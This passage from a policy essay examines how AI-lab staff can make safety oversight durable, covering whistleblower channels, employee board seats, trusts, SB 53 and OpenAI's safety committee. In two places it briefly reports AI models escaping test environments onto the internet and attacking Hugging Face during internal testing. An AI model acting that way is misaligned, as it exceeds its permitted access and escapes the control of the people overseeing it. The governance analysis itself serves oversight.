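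Leaving out the second document would widen the group to 40, but might also remove the evidence that makes the report convincing. An outside recipient can reduce this problem by reading the full report and giving managers a version without the identifying details. If the outsider has to ask for the two documents, the request may expose the five people. An outsider who collects test results and release papers every month would already have both documents.

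OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the 2026 policy omits that ban, although OpenAI still promises to respect anonymity. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters either. A useful ban would cover searching access records and comparing writing styles, and someone outside the company would check the log of who had searched those records.

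LawAI warns that restricting a channel to covered employees makes reporters easier to identify. Opening it to everyone helps, especially if people may pass on what a colleague told them. If staff often report what they have heard, then even when only five people saw both documents behind a report, those five are not the only suspects. Research on corporate hotlines also found that second-hand reports contributed to effective programmes, according to National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers “reflects a positive feedback culture”*.

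### Why more reports can be a good sign

That research comes from the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from a reporting-system provider that SHRM's *Whistleblowers* identifies as NAVEX Global.

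An earlier version of the study used 1.2 million reports, according to Transparency International's *Blowing the whistle for corporate success*. It compared companies that used their reporting systems more with companies that used them less. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, found that a one standard deviation increase in use, a typical amount of variation between companies, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements the next year. SHRM reports reductions of 6.9% and 20.4% over three years.

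This can happen because the number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and how many of them staff are willing to report. Suppose one company has 40 problems and staff report 10% of them, while another has 20 problems and staff report 60%. The first company receives four reports and the second receives 12. The second has three times as many reports but half as many problems, and its managers haven't heard about eight of them, compared with 36 at the first.

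In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch cite earlier research that associated external whistleblowing with more lawsuits and worse performance later. People often report externally after managers have ignored them, so a company with many external reports and few internal ones has particular reason to worry.

The study does not prove that a hotline prevents lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. The study also covers matters such as theft, harassment and falsified accounts, which investigators can usually check more easily than a prediction that a model is dangerous.

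Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes Stubben and Welch as finding that companies with rapid growth or weak governance were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. Anthropic, which is hiring rapidly, fits the first description. New employees may not know whom to trust, and managers at a fast-growing company may be too busy to follow up on reports. An AI company like this shouldn't assume that it has few problems because it receives few reports.

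### Terms to demand

The most valuable change would be to send reports to a recipient outside management, such as an independent ombuds office or a law firm that does no other work for the company. The recipient should have technical experts and secure access to the relevant models and documents. Management already lets outside evaluators and auditors see confidential material under agreements that restrict its use, and similar agreements could address its worries about leaks. The recipient should be funded for several years at a time, and management should not be able to dismiss it while a case is open.

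Staff should also ask for terms that fill the gaps in SB 53 and the published policies:

- The company will not punish anyone for a good-faith report, even if the evidence turns out to be too weak for "reasonable cause". This covers reports to the outside recipient.
- The recipient acknowledges every report within two business days and sends monthly updates. Within 60 days, the company gives a written answer to the safety concern itself.
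- A reporter who disagrees with the answer can appeal to directors who are not executives. If a serious danger remains, the recipient may take it to the attorney general.
- Nobody may try to identify an anonymous reporter, and the recipient can check for attempts.

Published figures would help outsiders judge whether the channel works. Every year the recipient could publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the time taken to answer them and how many led to a change. It could also ask reporters whether they had suffered retaliation. Publishing such figures would not be unusual, since 54% of the 70 companies in a Dutch study that AIWI cites already published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The recipient should do the counting, because managers could make the total look better by reclassifying reports as ordinary discussions. It should publish totals for the whole company,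 because listing "one report from the biosecurity team" could expose the person who made it.

These terms belong in a contract with the recipient that also gives employees the right to enforce them. OpenAI's policy banned seeking out people who had made reports, but the company removed that ban from the main text after just over a year, without needing anyone's consent.

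## Employee seats on the board

Even when a reporting channel works well, the directors decide what to do about a warning, and employees have almost no say in who the directors are. A seat on the board would give an employee much more power than signing a petition does. Directors vote on who runs the company, receive board papers, question the chief executive in person and can have their dissent recorded in the minutes. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, they may also inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role.

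One director can rarely block a decision. But a Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing, so a single director can force a discussion by refusing. A charter can also give one director more power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the forum writer loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required that certain matters be approved by either 61% of directors or the one director whom preferred shareholders elected. Investors had leverage because the company needed their money, and staff who have leverage could ask for a similar right.

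In November 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was one of four directors who voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Sutskever expressed regret and signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign. He sat on the board as a cofounder, not as an elected representative, but an elected employee director would face the same pressure from colleagues.

### How Germany does it

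Codetermination is a legal right of employees to elect some of a company's directors. Large German companies have two boards. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them. Employee representatives sit on the supervisory board, and their share of the seats depends on the size of the workforce in Germany:

- **More than 500 employees:** one third of the seats
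- **More than 2,000 employees:** half of the seats.

In the upper tier, the shareholders' side can still outvote the employees' side. If no candidate for chair wins a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone. If a vote is tied twice, the chair gets an extra vote, so on a board of 12 the shareholders' side can win by seven votes to six. One of the employee seats also goes to a senior manager, who may have more sympathy with management. Only the coal and steel industries have full parity, with a neutral member to break ties.

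The supervisory board must approve certain major transactions. If it refuses, management can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule it with three quarters of the votes cast.

If these rules applied to Anthropic's whole workforce of about 5,300, employees and their unions would fill six of 12 supervisory seats. Their share would fall to a third if automation cut the workforce to 2,000, and they could lose their seats altogether at 500. A growing company can avoid having to give employees half the seats by becoming a European company, a legal form available across the EU, before its workforce passes 2,000. The conversion usually freezes the employees' existing share of seats.

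### What employee directors changed

A German reform in August 1994 created a natural experiment. Until then, stock corporations of almost any size had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for most older ones. Two similar companies could therefore face different rules for decades because one had incorporated a few months earlier.

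In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used German social security records to compare companies founded shortly before and after the 1994 change. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, to check whether other changes that year could explain the results.

Jäger and colleagues found that putting employees on company boards had no effect on wages or on workers' share of income. Companies with employee directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, according to a summary of their working paper. The study also found no evidence of lower revenue or employment, according to a Cato Institute research brief. Critics of codetermination had long predicted that workers would use their seats to take a larger share of profits, and that owners would respond by investing less.

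In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence and found that effects on workers and companies were mostly zero or slightly positive. They also examined national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effect on the economy as a whole. One explanation they give is that the laws give workers little real authority, and another is that countries with such laws already have strong informal ways for workers to be heard.

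Studies of the Nordic countries found similar results. In 1991, Finland gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 staff. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer's *Voice at Work* (2021) found that this right did not change how many people quit. Companies became slightly more productive and more likely to survive. Interviews and surveys suggested that representation helped people share information more than it increased workers' power.

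In Norway, employees of companies with worker directors earn more, but those companies also tend to be larger and more unionised. Christine Blandhol and colleagues accounted for these differences in a 2020 study and found that worker directors had little effect on pay.

These studies weaken the objection that a minority of employee directors would deter investment, although the German reform mainly affected small and medium-sized companies, which differ greatly from a frontier AI developer. None of the studies measured safety decisions, so they cannot show whether an employee director would get a risky release delayed.

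Workers plainly want higher pay, but the wage results show that holding a third of the seats did not get it for them, so a single director seems unlikely to win a costly delay that staff may not agree on. However, German unions usually negotiate pay outside the boardroom, so the directors may not have tried to raise it. The Finnish interviews suggest a more realistic benefit, which is that directors hear bad news they would otherwise miss.

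Employee seats on a board do not guarantee that hidden problems will come to light. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company cheated on diesel emissions tests, and the fraud became public only when American regulators exposed it in 2015. An employee director can raise a hidden problem only if somebody tells them about it, so a seat works best alongside a reporting channel.

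Management can also win over a representative. In 2008 a German court convicted Klaus Volkert, who had headed Volkswagen's works council and sat on its supervisory board, over nearly €2 million in illicit bonuses from managers. An AI company that accepts an employee director should therefore publish everything it pays that person.

### Who appoints Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has had a seven-seat board since its stock-market listing in November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of that vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement.

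Seven cofounders control the special share through a company of their own. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how to vote it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in that company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders, including staff, would then elect the three directors.

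The trust has grown more powerful over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would first choose one of five directors and later three. The trust has five trustee positions with renewable one-year terms, and the existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote.

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one position on the trust was vacant. The other trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; national security expert Richard Fontaine; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily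 management. Its influence comes mainly from choosing directors.

The trust's majority is also narrow. In early October, loops reported that one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, much as a German chair can. A trust that is slow to fill a vacancy can therefore temporarily lose control of the board.

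Anthropic's employees have a small formal role. The company's *Form S-1* (2026) describes Class E shares, which go to employees other than the cofounders and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders need employees' votes to do this, employees can protect the trust by refusing or help weaken it by agreeing.

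### Who appoints OpenAI's directors

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI but can appoint and remove every director on the company's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces this power to a 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to a large extent they supervise themselves.

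One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that can halt a release and sits only on the foundation's board. Another is Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who joined the foundation's board in September and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. Staff do not elect any of these people.

OpenAI cannot change the memorandum alone, but it can request changes. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if it did so because its structure was hurting a planned stock-market listing. At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold shares with extra votes, so staff would need the founders' support to win a board seat.

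### Four ways in

**Electing a director** would give staff the most direct influence. Delaware law allows a charter to give one class of shares the right to elect a director, and only that class can then remove the director without cause. Anthropic could add this right to its Class E shares, but the founders would have to agree because they control the general vote that a charter change normally needs.

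If Anthropic added an eighth seat for staff, the trust would elect only half the board. The chief executive might then decide tied votes, if the old tie-breaking rule survived the listing. The trust would keep its majority if staff instead took one of the three seats that the founders control, or if the company added two seats, one for staff and one for the trust, which would then elect five of nine directors.

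**A non-voting observer** attends board meetings and can speak. An observer's rights come from an agreement, which may let the company withhold papers or ask the observer to leave. Christiano's role at OpenAI shows that a frontier developer can accept this arrangement, although the foundation, rather than employees, chose him.

**A trustee chosen by staff** would help select most of Anthropic's directors. If there is still a vacancy among the trustees, three of the four current trustees could fill it with someone elected by staff, without changing the share structure. The new trustee would have to be an outsider with no financial stake in the company.

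**A right to petition the trust** would let a set number of employees require the trustees to consider a concern and answer in writing. According to the 2023 account of the trust, the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major board actions. If they still have that right, they could sometimes consider a petition before the board acted.

| Way in | Access to board papers | Voting power | Who could end it |
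|---|---|---|---|
| Elected director | Yes | One vote on the board | Those who can amend the charter |
| Observer | Usually, with exceptions | None | The parties to the agreement |
| Staff-chosen trustee | Only what the trust receives | One of five votes on four directors | The other trustees, when the term ends |
| Petition right | No | None | Those who can amend the trust's rules |

At Anthropic, a staff-chosen trustee looks like the best of the four options. The trustee would help choose a majority of the board, and would neither profit from a rising share price nor depend on management for a job. The main weaknesses are the one-year term and limited access to information. To address the short term, staff could ask for a written rule that reserves the position for their nominee. To get more information, they could also ask for an observer.

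At OpenAI, the foundation could promise to appoint one director from a shortlist elected by staff. It wouldn't need anyone else's consent, but it could later drop the promise unless it became part of the memorandum with the attorney general.

### Objections to an employee director

A staff-elected director could not simply follow colleagues' instructions, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the people who elected them. But Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model can be fulfilling that duty. At Alphabet or Meta, the director would have to argue that the delay served the company's long-term interests.

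Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed public benefit corporation, a group with $2 million in shares can sue, and a few researchers at Anthropic could easily own that much. They would probably struggle to win, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal conflict.

A more serious problem is that staff own shares too. If an early release raised the share price by 10%, an employee with $4 million in shares would gain $400,000. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. At the time, a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion was in doubt. Money may not explain their choice, since some employees were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Still, a director they elected that week would almost certainly have voted to bring him back.

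Anthropic's founders have far more money at stake than an employee director would. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. An employee director would therefore have a smaller conflict of interest than some people already on the board. Staff could reduce it further by electing an outsider, or by requiring their director to keep all of his or her shares for several years. Neither step would stop employees from voting for whoever promised the fastest growth.

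Confidentiality makes it hard for employees to judge the work of the director they elect. German employee representatives have the same duty of secrecy as other supervisory board members, and a Delaware director cannot circulate board papers either. Staff could ask the board to approve a short statement after each major release, saying whether directors saw the safety results beforehand and whether any dissented.

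A director of a listed company can also make a serious disagreement public by resigning. If a director resigns over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this is the reason, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days. It must also publish any letter the director wrote about it. The letter should leave out trade secrets, but even a letter without details would alert regulators and investors. Because a director can do this only once, threatening to resign may be more useful than resigning.

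The last objection is that the other directors can outvote or bypass one employee. On a seven-person board, the employee's vote is decisive only if the other six split evenly. Managers may also settle the question in a committee or on a call before the board meets. At Anthropic, a dangerous release may not come to the board at all. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could find no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring it.

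Staff who ask for a board seat should therefore also ask for a place on any committee that handles safety, and for a list of decisions that only the full board can make.

### What Congress has proposed and what staff have requested

Two bills introduced in 2018 would have given American workers board seats, but Congress has passed neither. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* would have let employees elect at least 40% of directors at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Senator Tammy Baldwin's *Reward Work Act* would have given employees of listed companies a third of the seats.

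Both bills would require three employee directors on a seven-person board. At Anthropic, those directors could take the three seats that the founders control, and the trust would keep its majority. At OpenAI, Warren's bill would end the foundation's power to choose the whole board. Founders would therefore have strong reasons to oppose such a law.

A company can also grant a seat voluntarily. In 1980 Chrysler was close to bankruptcy and needed concessions from its workers, so it gave a board seat to the president of their union, Douglas Fraser. His successor kept the seat until 1991, when Chrysler shrank the board and dropped the union's representative. The seat outlasted the crisis by several years, but it was insecure because the workers had no legal right to it. To secure a seat, AI staff would need to get it written into the company's charter, with an outsider's consent required for any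 change.

Google employees asked for an employee representative on the board in 2018, when about 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google soon dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims but did not grant the seat. The main AI staff campaigns of 2026 do not appear to have asked for a board seat. DeepMind's organisers want an independent ethics body, and the signatories of the "pacing the frontier" petition addressed the government.

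OpenAI's staff came closest to board representation in 2023. Their letter demanded Altman's return and two new independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Taylor became chair of the board within days.

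## Process commitments that management cannot drop alone

An employee director can ask for an outside safety test before every release, but the other directors can outvote them each time. A process commitment makes such tests mandatory ahead of time, though the company can still decide as it likes after following the procedure. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2014, and staff who want new ones to last can learn from what happened to the old ones.

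### How people who disagree about a model can agree on a procedure

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why staff who disagree about a model's safety could support the same test. Releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and cancelling a release would lose 100 units of benefit. Delaying the release for an outside test would lose 5 units. The test would pass every safe model and catch four out of five dangerous ones, which the company would then fix.

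Cancelling makes sense only to someone who puts the chance of danger above 10%, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. The test makes sense to anyone who puts it above 0.625%, because 0.625% × 0.8 × 1,000 = 5. A researcher who estimates 2% and a colleague who estimates 40% will disagree about cancelling the release, but both gain from the test. The test is also easier for managers to accept than a ban, since they keep the final decision.

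The pessimist can reasonably object that a pass only lowers the chance of danger from 40% to about 12%, which is still high enough to justify cancelling, and that the company can now cite the test in its defence. A test that caught 95% of dangerous models would lower the chance to about 3%. Pessimists should therefore bargain hard over the quality of the test, including who chooses the evaluator, how long the evaluator gets and whether it sees the final version of the model.

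A useful commitment would also require an outside check before the company uses a powerful model internally or tests its hacking skills. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July during internal testing, so a check only before release would have come too late. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that models in training had found a way onto the internet two months before that attack.

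Staff could also ask for written reasons whenever an executive overrules the safety team. Before the release, the executive would sign a short note giving the team's advice and the reasons for rejecting it, and send a copy to the directors responsible for safety. The note would make a careless decision harder to deny later, though it could not prevent one by itself. The rule should also cover decisions to resume work after an incident. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody overruled them, so a rule limited to overrides would not have required a note.

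A third procedure is to notify staff before a safety rule changes. A company that cannot meet its own rule in time for a release is tempted to relax it. If all changes take effect only 60 days after staff see the draft, relaxing the rule will not help with a release planned for next week. Employees also get time to object while they can still influence the decision.

### What became of earlier promises

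Google accepted an ethics board for DeepMind when it bought the company in 2014, but the board met only once. According to Lovely, its members included Google cofounder Larry Page and Toby Ord, a scholar of existential risk. Google does not appear to have explained publicly why the board never met again. It had kept the membership secret, so outsiders could not notice that the board had stopped meeting.

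**Google's limits on weapons work.** In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breached international norms. It removed the list in February 2025 and needed nobody else's consent to do so. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, denied that this was a compromise made to build more advanced AI. As Lovely recounts, he pointed to greater geopolitical uncertainty and said that companies needed to work with governments because democratic values might not prevail. Lovely suspects that Hassabis may instead have given up a principle to keep his influence. The DeepMind union's demand for a ban on technology meant to harm people would restore much of the 2018 list.

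In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on controlling superintelligent AI. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would do the research. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share. OpenAI later told senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just this team's.

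OpenAI published no accounts that would let an outsider check this. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had in July 2023. Once the company had ten times as much, the same quantity would be 2% of the total. A promise of resources needs to name the recipient, set the amount as a percentage of the company's capacity at any given time, and let an outsider inspect the records.

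In the first version of its **Responsible Scaling Policy**, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company kept an important part of the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those safeguards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

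In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that omitted the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, then the officer responsible for the policy, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic promised regular risk reports instead, with outside review in some circumstances. It published the change and its reasons, as its rules for amending the policy required, but those rules did not prevent it from removing the promise.

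AI companies have kept some promises that had nothing to back them up, so Lovely is too sweeping in calling such promises "marketing". Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in 2025, and it refused to drop its limits on military use under heavy pressure from the Pentagon. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after judging that the model might have reached its highest category of hacking risk. However, the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. In these few cases, companies accepted delays but would not commit to an open-ended stop while rivals continued. Kept promises get less publicity than broken ones, so the true record may be somewhat better.

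Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause is somewhat persuasive, because if only one company stops, its rivals may take the lead. A law avoids this problem by binding all of them, which may be why companies sometimes ask for rules they would not adopt alone. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to make companies monitor models during development, a year after lobbying against SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

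### Six legal forms a promise can take

The same procedure can last a week or decades, depending on its legal form. The table ranks six forms from weakest to strongest by how hard it is for the people who would gain from dropping a promise to drop it alone. Two of the five tests for a durable safeguard were who can amend a promise and who can enforce it.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach |
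|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Management, sometimes with the board's approval | Usually nobody, unless the company misled investors or the public |
| Employment contract | The company and the employee, though the company can often make new terms a condition of staying | The employee |
| Corporate charter | The directors and a majority of shareholders' votes, plus anyone with a veto | Shareholders |
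| Independent trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | The attorney general or the company |
| Statute | The legislature, or Congress by overriding state law | Whoever the statute names |

Of the four failed or weakened promises above, only the ethics board was part of a contract. The others were company policy.

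An employment contract gives staff the right to sue, which makes it better than a policy while they have jobs. It works well for a personal right, such as an engineer's right to read the safety team's advice, but poorly for a duty to the public, because a court may struggle to say what one engineer lost when the company skipped an outside test. A collective agreement solves part of this problem where the law makes it enforceable.

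A charter binds the company regardless of who works there, but how well it protects a commitment depends on whose votes are needed to change it. At Anthropic, the founders control the general shareholder vote. If amending a clause requires only that vote and the directors' approval, the clause would do little to restrain a board that agrees with the founders. The company could strengthen the clause by also requiring someone else's consent to any change.

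Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play that role. Until at least 2025, the company's board could change the Responsible Scaling Policy after *consulting* the trust. Requiring the trust's *consent* instead would be a small change in wording, but it would give the trustees a veto. Even then, under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' agreement. The company and certain large, long-standing shareholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement, but employees as such could not.

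An attorney general ranks above a trust because a public official does not depend on the company for appointment or funding. A statute ranks highest because changing it takes a public vote in the legislature and usually the governor's signature. But an agreement that gives a named committee the power to stop a release may be worth more than a statute that only requires companies to describe their plans.

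### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a public purpose into their charters, and this looks like a ready-made safeguard. But only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to weigh that purpose, and section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets a minimum for what they must own between them:

- At an unlisted company, they need 2% of all shares.
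- At a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Staff shareholders qualify on the same terms as anyone else. A few Anthropic researchers could easily meet the threshold, but OpenAI is unlisted. In September it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that valuation, 2% is $28 billion, and five hundred employees with $10 million each would own less than a fifth of that.

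Only shares that employees own count, so unvested stock and unexercised options do not. In a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, they must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision they are challenging, and must keep some until the case ends. Someone who sells everything on leaving therefore loses the right to sue, but a dismissed researcher who keeps enough vested shares does not. The right is unusually durable in that it does not depend on having a job.

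It is much less useful for winning a case, because courts usually defer to directors unless they have a personal conflict, and under Delaware law owning the company's shares does not by itself create one. Charters commonly protect directors from paying damages, so staff could usually hope for, at most, an order to reconsider or stop a decision.

A cheaper step is to ask for documents. Any Delaware shareholder, even one with a single share, may inspect board minutes and papers for a proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct for which there is some credible evidence. A promise that executives will put their reasons in writing and send them to the board makes this right more useful, because it gives shareholders a board paper to request.

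### How OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows how a weak promise can be strengthened. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. At that time the board could have withdrawn this power on its own. Eight months later OpenAI wanted to restructure its business and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Like AI staff, the attorneys general had temporary leverage, because undoing a completed restructuring would have been far harder than preventing it. They used this leverage to get the committee's power to delay releases into writing.

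Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, not to the company. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives its safety papers. In safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

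If OpenAI broke these terms, California's attorney general could take it to court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware obtained similar commitments, and its attorney general represents the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general can therefore act if California's does not.

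The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. The names of the models and the lengths of the delays are not public, so the testimony shows that the committee can slow a release but not that it could stop one the company badly wanted. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed by KPBS (2025), expected the committee to play a "pretty active role".

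Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do so. Its members serve part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the escapes from test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. The foundation could fix the staffing problem itself. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the people and technology that the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

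The memorandum's wording also has gaps. The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require the attorney general's consent. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI promised the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases. OpenAI could answer that a duty to give notice of changes implies a right to make them. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before changing its mission or ending the foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study the plan, but the memorandum includes no express veto.

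More specific duties have worked better. OpenAI had a year to find a second foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. In September, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not done so. Paul Christiano's appointment that month, which Stokel-Walker reports, met the requirement a few weeks before the deadline. This is one example, and OpenAI might have appointed him anyway, but a deadline lets outsiders see a breach as soon as it happens.

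Employees cannot sue under the memorandum because they are not parties to it. They can tell the attorney general that managers have bypassed the committee, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may not protect them, because it covers reports of violations of law and breaking an agreement may not be one. OpenAI staff should ask the company to write the committee's power to halt releases into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, so that ignoring the committee would also break a statute.

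### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company chooses most of the content, but once it publishes a procedure in the framework, skipping that procedure is unlawful, and any employee may report it. If the framework gives an outside evaluator four weeks with each new model, releasing a model after two weeks breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

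SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to outside assessment, but doesn't require the company to use outside assessors. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found several commitments weakened or missing. The older document commits OpenAI to work with third parties on evaluations, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it mostly covers models released to customers.

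OpenAI might still face penalties for breaking the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that the attorney general could argue that the definition covers both the Preparedness Framework and the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53. If OpenAI claims to follow the Preparedness Framework and doesn't, it may also be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But these arguments are harder to win than a case about a clear promise in the SB 53 document, so staff should check which document contains a procedure before counting it as a success.

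The larger weakness is that the company can amend its framework without anyone's permission. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require an official to approve it. A company could perhaps drop its outside test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change nearly a month later. The attorney general could object that an unpublished change has no effect, since the company must comply with the framework it has published. LawAI notes that employees may report a missing justification, but by then customers would already have the model.

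A clause in the framework could close this gap, such as "No change to this framework, including this sentence, takes effect until 60 days after we have published it with our reasons." Management would then violate the framework if it dropped either the outside test or the notice rule without notice. It could still weaken the test by publishing the change and its reasons and then waiting 60 days, but staff, journalists and legislators would have that time to respond.

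Other limits come from the statute, which AGORA reproduces in full. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from the published framework, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the complete version for five years. Staff should make sure no essential part of a promised procedure appears only in the removed text. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, so a military contract that required immediate delivery of a model might override a promised test.

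Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and Anthropic earns the maximum of $1 million in about 15 minutes. A court order would worry a company more. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and SB 53's duties add to those under other laws. If courts agree that a company violating its own framework is an unlawful business practice, they could block a release until the company completes the procedure it promised.

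### A promise that is only "morally binding"

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
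2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

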